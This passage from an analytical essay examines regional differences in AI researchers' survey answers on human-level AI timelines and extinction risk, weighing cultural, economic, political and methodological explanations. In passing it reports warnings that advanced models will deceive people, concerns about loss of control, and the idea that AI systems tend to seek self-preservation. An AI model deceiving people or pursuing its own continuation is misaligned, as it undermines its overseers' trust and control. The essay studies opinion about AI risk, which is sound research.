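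A mild preference for the middle of the scale could substantially raise answers to the extinction question. Someone who believes 5% but moves a tenth of the way towards 50% gives 9.5%, which most people would round to 10%. The same shift towards an equal split (20% each) would raise "extremely bad" only from 5% to 6.5%, which many people would round back to 5%. But a preference for equal shares should also have lowered the Asian figure for "on balance good" and raised the one for "on balance bad", and the actual differences went the other way.

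A habit of giving higher numbers fits both medians for the worst outcomes and Chinese graduates' generally higher trust ratings in 2019. But it doesn't explain why Asian graduates put more probability on good outcomes and less on bad ones, so they would still have to be more hopeful about HLMI.

The timeline questions offer a good test of whether Asian graduates simply prefer higher numbers, because a higher answer has opposite effects in the two versions. With fixed years, answering 60% instead of 50% for year 20 makes HLMI seem closer. With fixed probabilities, answering 24 years instead of 20 for a 50% chance makes it seem further away. A preference for higher numbers should therefore make Asian graduates' timelines shorter than others' in the first version and longer in the second. If they were shorter in both, this preference couldn't explain the timeline gap. The 2016 and 2019 regressions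 adjusted for the version people saw, but the published results don't give the regional gap separately for each.

Overconfidence would also show in the timelines. An overconfident forecaster puts the dates for a 10% and a 90% chance of HLMI too close together, though the forecast as a whole may be too early or too late. Comparing the gap between those dates across regions would show whether it was unusually narrow for Chinese graduates.

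How a question presents low probabilities can affect answers far more than any plausible regional habit in using probability scales. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think expertise and quantitative training might reduce this effect among AI researchers. Even a much smaller effect could move a median from 10% to 5%, so a survey could test whether the regional gap persists by showing the example odds to half the respondents in each region.

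### Asking language models instead

In Kauk's study of 241 language models, those from Chinese developers gave extinction estimates with 1.25 times the odds of those from US developers (95% interval 1.03 to 1.52). If a US model answered 10%, a similar Chinese model would answer about 12%, with a range from just over 10% to 14%. A joint test of all differences between US, Chinese and other developers wasn't significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069), so the evidence for a regional difference is fairly weak. The models may also be repeating published polls, so their answers are evidence about models, not researchers. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources. Kauk used a single English prompt, so the study can't show whether the models would answer differently in Chinese. A bilingual version could give every model the English question and several Chinese translations,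 each with a different phrase for "disempowerment", and compare each model's answers. This would be cheap, since all the queries in the original study cost about $35. Comparing the Chinese translations would be more useful than comparing English with Chinese, because differences between translations would identify phrases that translators should test on people before using them in a survey. A difference between English and Chinese would be hard to interpret, because changing the language may also change which training text influences the answer.

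## Cultural and political explanations tested against the surveys

If sampling and language don't account for all the regional gaps, the rest may reflect real differences in opinion that come from culture or politics. Any such explanation must fit three results. Asian graduates expected human-level AI sooner than North Americans in every survey from 2016 to 2023. In 2023 they also gave more probability to good long-run outcomes, and their median on the extinction question was 10% instead of 5%. Several of the usual explanations fit the first two results, but most of them either predict that Asian graduates would worry less about extinction than others or predict nothing about it.

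### Optimism about technology

The most common cultural explanation is that people in Asia are more optimistic about technology in general. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, reports that people in Western and Northern countries worry more about harm from AI than people in South and East Asia do, and that China is consistently one of the most optimistic countries. Corvino and Li drew a similar conclusion from their survey of Chinese students.

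People who think technology usually succeeds will probably expect researchers to overcome the remaining obstacles to HLMI sooner, and expect more good to come of it. The Asian graduates' answers match both predictions. But such optimists should also think extinction less likely, and the Asian graduates gave it a higher probability.

People working in industry were also more hopeful than average in 2023. Their median probabilities were 12.75% for an extremely good outcome and 30% for an on balance good one, compared with 10% and 25% among academics. These are close to the Asian medians of 15% and 30%. But industry researchers' median on the extinction question was 5%, the same as academics'. If Asian graduates worked in industry more often than others, that could explain some of their hopefulness but not their higher extinction median.

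The World Values Survey now includes a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analyzed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories. Of the 33,803 who gave a judgment, 57% called AI good. Flanders and Nungsari then trained a model to predict these judgments from people's answers to other questions. The best predictor was whether a person thought science and technology make the world better, and it was among the leading predictors in every country.

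Removing the question on science made the model only slightly less accurate. Given one person who called AI good and one who called it bad, the model rated the first as more favorable about 77% of the time with the question and about 75% without it. Other answers, such as those on education and trust in experts, presumably contain much of the same information.

General optimism about technology is therefore a good predictor of differences between people in the same country, but a poor predictor of differences between countries. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the countries into three groups by their people's values, without using the answers about AI.

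| Group | Asian members | Other members | Called AI good for humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious and traditional | Bangladesh, Indonesia | Egypt, Morocco | 65.7% |
| Mixed | Malaysia, Pakistan | Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% |
| Secular and liberal | Japan, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Slovakia, Sweden, United States | 61.0% |

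The first group was the most favorable to AI but the least optimistic about science and technology. Its percentage is somewhat uncertain because it leaves out people who hadn't heard of AI, who were especially common in Indonesia and Egypt. All three groups include Asian countries, and on these values Japan and Singapore are closer to Sweden than to Pakistan. It is therefore doubtful that "Asian optimism" describes a single cultural trait. The data don't cover China or India, where most of the Asian graduates in the 2016 survey had studied.

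### Why public opinion may not carry over to researchers

Recent polls also suggest North Americans, rather than Asians, may be the unusual group. According to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans see AI's current effect on society as negative and 10% as positive, while most call it mixed. In a 32-country survey in 2026, Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse. Ipsos found people in Canada, Australia and Britain were also more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere.

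North American graduates gave lower extinction estimates than Asian graduates, the opposite of what we would expect if AI researchers shared the attitudes of the public where they grew up. North American graduates did give less probability to good outcomes than Asian graduates, as the polls would suggest. But so did graduates from the remaining regions, most of them European, and nervousness about AI in English-speaking countries can't explain that.

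Public attitudes may not carry over to researchers, partly because researchers have chosen to spend their careers on AI. Most of them probably think that science improves the world, wherever they come from. If so, this belief, which best predicts the public's views of AI, varies too little among researchers to produce much of a gap between regions.

Averages for a country or a type of person are also weak predictors of any one member's views. Flanders and Nungsari divided their respondents into eleven types according to their values and social position. The share calling AI good ranged from 49% to 62% across the types, but differences between types accounted for only 0.7% of the variation between individuals. Even if researchers from two regions were typical of two very different types, most of their disagreement would be within each region.

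Familiarity with AI also matters, even within one city. Corvino and Li found that students at Tsinghua University were less likely than students at Peking University to think AI would ever be more intelligent than humans. Tsinghua is the more scientific of the two, and its students said they were more familiar with AI. AI researchers know far more about AI than either group, and many Asian graduates have spent years abroad.

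Finally, polls about whether AI is good or bad don't measure the probability of a catastrophe. The Chinese students were much more optimistic than Americans about AI's overall effect, but only 49% said they worried little or not at all about its effects on their own lives, compared with 72% of American adults in an earlier poll. Like the Asian graduates, they seem to have been more hopeful than Americans on one question and more worried on another.

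### Growing up with rapid economic growth

People who have seen their country change very quickly may expect AI to change it quickly too. Flanders and Nungsari cite research in which people in many emerging economies trusted and accepted AI more than people in advanced economies did. Rapid growth is one possible reason. Between 1991 and 2016, China's economy grew about tenfold, while the American economy didn't quite double. A Chinese graduate in their thirties would have seen new technology arrive along with higher incomes for most of their life.

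This explanation predicts earlier timelines and higher hopes and, unlike general optimism, it also predicts differences within Asia. Japan's economy grew by only about a quarter over the same 25 years, so Japanese graduates should give later dates than Chinese and Indian graduates of the same age. Older South Korean graduates, who grew up during their country's fastest growth, should give earlier dates than younger ones. Nobody has published either comparison, but the 2016 results suggest that graduates from India, another fast-growing country, had early timelines like those of Chinese graduates.

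The European responses don't fit this explanation. European economies grew more slowly than the American one over this period, so European graduates should have given the latest dates for HLMI, but in 2016 they gave clearly earlier dates than North Americans. The explanation also gives no clear prediction for extinction, because people who expect rapid change might fear extinction more, or less if they have seen rapid change go well.

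### Stories and traditions about machines

Another explanation is that people learn to fear intelligent machines from Western stories but not from East Asian ones. In the 2018 Wired article *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, the technologist Joi Ito traced the difference to religion, arguing that Shinto doesn't separate humans sharply from other things, so a machine with something like a spirit seems less threatening to the Japanese. Others contrast *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* with Astro Boy, the friendly robot of Japanese comics.

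If this explanation were right, graduates of Japanese universities, at least, should give lower estimates of extinction and higher probabilities of good outcomes than Westerners. The Asian median for extinction was higher than the Western one, although the published results don't show what Japanese graduates answered. The explanation is of little use for predicting differences in timelines, because people could expect friendly robots just as soon as dangerous ones.

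The supposed difference in attitudes may not exist, either. In a 2007 study, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. Half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of a robot dog, so they weren't typical of their countries. But the study doesn't support the idea that Japanese culture makes people unusually comfortable with robots.

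A Japanese tradition, even if real, would poorly explain the views of Asian graduates as a whole, because many of them studied in China or India, whose religions and popular stories differ from Japan's and from each other's.

### Caution about sensitive questions in China

Some respondents in China may have hidden their opinions for fear of the authorities, a problem Corvino and Li acknowledge in their student survey. The survey was anonymous, but participants had to give the researchers their WeChat IDs to receive payment. Corvino and Li considered most of the questions apolitical, but not those on government regulation or cooperation with the United States.

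Political scientists measure this kind of caution with list experiments. Half the participants see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Suppose the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 2.1. The difference of 0.7 means about 70% agree with the sensitive statement. If 90% say they agree when researchers ask directly, about 20% of people have hidden their real opinion.

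Such experiments have found substantial self-censorship in China. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* reports that support for the political system was 16 to 22 percentage points higher when people were asked directly than in list experiments. Other experiments put the gap at anywhere from about 5 points to more than 25. Nicholson and Huang found in *Making the List* that people overstated their trust in the central government, although a majority trusted it even when they could answer indirectly. With the same method, they did not find majority support for the more controversial decision to remove the limit on presidential terms.

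These questions are about the government, and people seem to hide their views on basic political issues more than on economic ones. Extinction from AI is probably less sensitive than either. The students in the Chinese survey chose surveillance and loss of privacy as the most concerning risk of AI, although the state runs much of the surveillance in China. If they were willing to say that, they could probably have said they feared extinction.

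Self-censorship would also affect too few people to explain much. Only about one in ten of the Asian graduates in the 2019 survey lived in China. If a fifth of them hid an extinction estimate of 10% or more, the share of all Asian graduates giving such an estimate would fall by about two percentage points. However, the proportion living in China may have been higher in 2023, when AI Impacts contacted authors from more conferences. Some emigrants may be cautious too, because they have family in China or plan to return.

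If talk of extinction seems disloyal to a government that promotes AI, self-censorship would lower the Asian estimates, and the true gap would be wider than the published one. It would raise them only if respondents thought the government wanted them to express more worry than they felt. Self-censorship could more easily explain part of the Asian graduates' hopefulness, but the timeline gap was just as clear in 2016, when it seems to have included graduates from outside China.

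A list experiment on extinction itself would need a large sample. If the sensitive statement were "AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction" and each group had 500 people, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about three for a direct question to all 1,000. The list experiment could detect concealment as large as researchers have found for political support, but not a difference of a few points.

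### Public warnings by Chinese scientists

Several prominent scientists in China have publicly warned about AI, which suggests that the subject isn't forbidden. In October 2023, two Tsinghua professors, Zhang Ya-Qin and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety with the Western scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The participants called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

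Yao has continued to issue warnings, saying in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and calling for attention to existential risks. A Chinese AI safety body that Yao helps to lead had been founded shortly before. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Yao among the signatories of a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that Zhang also signed it.

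In 2026, both signed a declaration at the fifth dialogue, in London. It deals mainly with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also mentions possible loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems. Tsinghua University, one of China's leading state universities, publicized the event on its website in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). It would hardly have done so if the government considered such warnings disloyal.

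These examples are evidence against self-censorship about extinction, but they don't rule it out. Yao and Zhang are famous and well connected, so they can probably speak more freely than a doctoral student. Calling for safety in general is also less risky than criticizing a particular government policy.

The warnings can't show what most Chinese AI researchers think, because the signatories chose to sign. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Yao and Zhang have each signed several statements, so adding up signatures would count some people more than once. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues declined to sign, or how many agreed but never had the chance. We also can't work out a researcher's probability estimate from a signature, just as we can't from a yes-or-no survey answer.

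The way others collect such statements adds a further bias. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yao, two other leaders of the Chinese safety body and several officials. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, compiled the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. The list is good evidence that these people made these statements, but people who disagree with them wouldn't appear on it.

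Most of the statements also came too late to influence the 2023 survey, which closed on October 24 of that year. The conclusions of the first dialogue came out a week later. One exception was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed two international statements on AI risk in the spring of 2023 and told the UN Security Council in July that AI might one day cause human extinction.

### Official policy

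Researchers may also take their views from governments and the media. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* attributes Chinese optimism about technology at least partly to government and media narratives. Official messages could make researchers more or less worried about extinction, depending on what governments say. The Chinese and American positions have moved apart since 2023.

China's leaders now promote AI while warning about losing control of it. In July 2026, Xi Jinping set out principles for governing AI worldwide (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi, 2026). The summary from China's State Council (2026) lists openness and innovation first, and keeping AI secure and under human control second. Xi also asked countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far in dealing with AI. He called for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency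 responses to keep AI under control, in remarks quoted by the German broadcaster DW.

At a White House summit in September 2026, Xi urged safeguards on AI and Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They disagreed again over international rules in Shenzhen on November 19, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

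The speeches in which the Chinese government talks more about control cannot explain why Asian graduates gave higher extinction estimates, because the estimates are three years older. China had already warned about loss of control in July 2023, when its UN ambassador told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse", but American researchers were hearing at least as much about extinction that year. In November 2023, just after the survey, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for international cooperation on AI risks.

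Official policy is an even worse explanation for the timeline gap. The Chinese government published its national plan for AI in 2017, a year after the first AI Impacts survey found that Chinese graduates had much shorter timelines than Americans. Chinese policy also can't easily explain the short timelines of graduates from India. Official policy fits the Asian graduates' hopefulness about HLMI better, because Chinese officials present AI as a great benefit if people can control it.

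A future survey could test whether official positions influence researchers. Since 2023, the American government has become more hostile to international rules, while the Chinese government has continued to call for them. If official positions do have an influence, extinction estimates should have fallen among researchers living in the United States relative to those living in China. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because AI has also advanced a great deal since 2023, and that may have changed researchers' estimates.

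### National competition

Rivalry between countries could shorten timelines, because governments and companies that fear falling behind spend more on AI. It could also raise the risk of extinction, because they may spend less time on safety. Chinese officials also make the second argument. MIRI quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who in January 2025 called reckless competition between countries a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

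Unlike optimism, a race between the United States and China would explain both earlier timelines and a higher extinction estimate. But the race affects everyone, wherever they studied, so it could produce a regional gap only if Asian graduates thought it was more intense or more dangerous than others did. The 2019 ratings of US-China competition provide weak evidence of this for Chinese graduates and none for other Asian graduates.

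The Asian graduates' hopefulness is also hard to explain by competition between countries. People who expect a dangerous race should think bad long-run outcomes are more likely, but the Asian medians for those outcomes were no higher than other groups'. Researchers could test the explanation by asking respondents how likely extinction would be if countries cooperated fully. If competition caused the regional gap, the gap should shrink or disappear in those answers.

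### Trust in institutions

People who trust governments and companies may expect them to manage AI well. In the 2019 survey, Chinese graduates trusted most organizations more than American graduates did. This would explain why Asian graduates gave more probability to good outcomes, but it would also predict a lower extinction estimate. And it would predict a difference between Chinese graduates and other Asian graduates, who trusted Chinese institutions as little as the Americans did.

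Flanders and Nungsari describe a second possibility, in which people welcome AI because they distrust the humans it might replace, such as corrupt officials. Trust could therefore make people either more or less favorable to AI, and the results are mixed. In two of the three groups of countries, people who thought their institutions were competent and honest were more likely to call AI good. But in the model covering all 24 countries, greater confidence in the government was sometimes associated with a less favorable view of AI, after controlling for people's other answers.

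Trust also depends on the institution. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, 53% of people in the median country trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A researcher who trusts their own government but not its rival could therefore be confident or worried, depending on which country they expect to build HLMI first.

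### Contact with groups that warn about extinction

Many of the organizations that campaign about extinction from AI are in the United States and Britain, so researchers there are more likely to meet their staff, attend their events or read their arguments. If those arguments persuade people, North American graduates should give higher extinction estimates than Asian graduates.

Some evidence links familiarity with AI safety research to concern about catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Many didn't know basic ideas from AI safety research. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. The experts who knew least about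 such ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe.

Field asked experts how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But there were only about ten safety researchers, and most came from a single fellowship program for people interested in AI risk. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, so a link between reading and worry doesn't show that the reading caused the worry.

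American graduates were more familiar with safety research than Chinese graduates in 2019, yet the North American median estimate for extinction in 2023 was half the Asian one. If contact with safety research does raise concern, the North American median should have been higher, so contact may have narrowed the regional gap instead of causing it.

It could also have the reverse effect on some people. Field observes that online debate about extinction has become tribal, with each side calling the other names. A researcher in California who finds the campaigners irritating might answer 1% to avoid sounding like one of them, while a researcher with no experience of the dispute might answer 5% or 10% without thinking of it as taking sides. This would fit the higher Asian median, but it is speculation. If it is right, unusually many people living in North America should have given answers at or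 near zero, which an analyst could check if the data include where respondents lived.

### Explanations compared with the results

The table shows how well each explanation fits the three results. The last column shows what each explanation predicts for a survey comparing Asian graduates living in Asia with those living in North America.

| Explanation | Earlier timelines | Higher extinction median | More hope for good outcomes | Asian graduates in Asia compared with those in North America |
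|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about technology | Fits | Predicts the opposite | Fits | Similar, if optimism forms early |
| Rapid economic growth | Fits Asia but not Europe | No clear prediction | Fits | Similar, if they grew up in the same period |
| Stories and traditions | No clear prediction | Predicts the opposite | Fits | Similar |
| Self-censorship in China | Poor fit | Probably predicts the opposite | Possible, small effect | Less worry in direct answers, in China only |
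| Official policy | Poor fit | Unclear | Fits for China | Closer to the government's position, in China only |
| National competition | Possible | Possible | Poor fit | Depends on how each group sees the race |
| Trust in institutions | No clear prediction | Predicts the opposite | Fits for China | Similar, judging by the 2019 results |
| Contact with groups that warn about extinction | No clear prediction | Predicts the opposite, unless it causes a backlash | No clear prediction | Less worry in Asia, or more if there is a backlash |

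The comparison would be most useful for separating the effects of childhood and education from those of current surroundings. If the two groups gave similar answers, optimism, growth and tradition would remain possible explanations, while self-censorship, official policy and contact with campaigners would look less important. If their answers differed, the reverse would be true. Dividing the group in Asia by country would also help, because self-censorship and Chinese policy should affect people in Beijing but not in Tokyo or Bangalore.

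The comparison couldn't separate the effects of optimism, growth and tradition, since people take all three influences with them when they move. To separate them, an analyst would need to compare graduates of different ages and from different Asian countries. Even before moving, emigrants may have differed from people who stayed. A survey could reduce this problem by asking the same people before and after they move, or by comparing emigrants with people who wanted to emigrate but couldn't get a visa.
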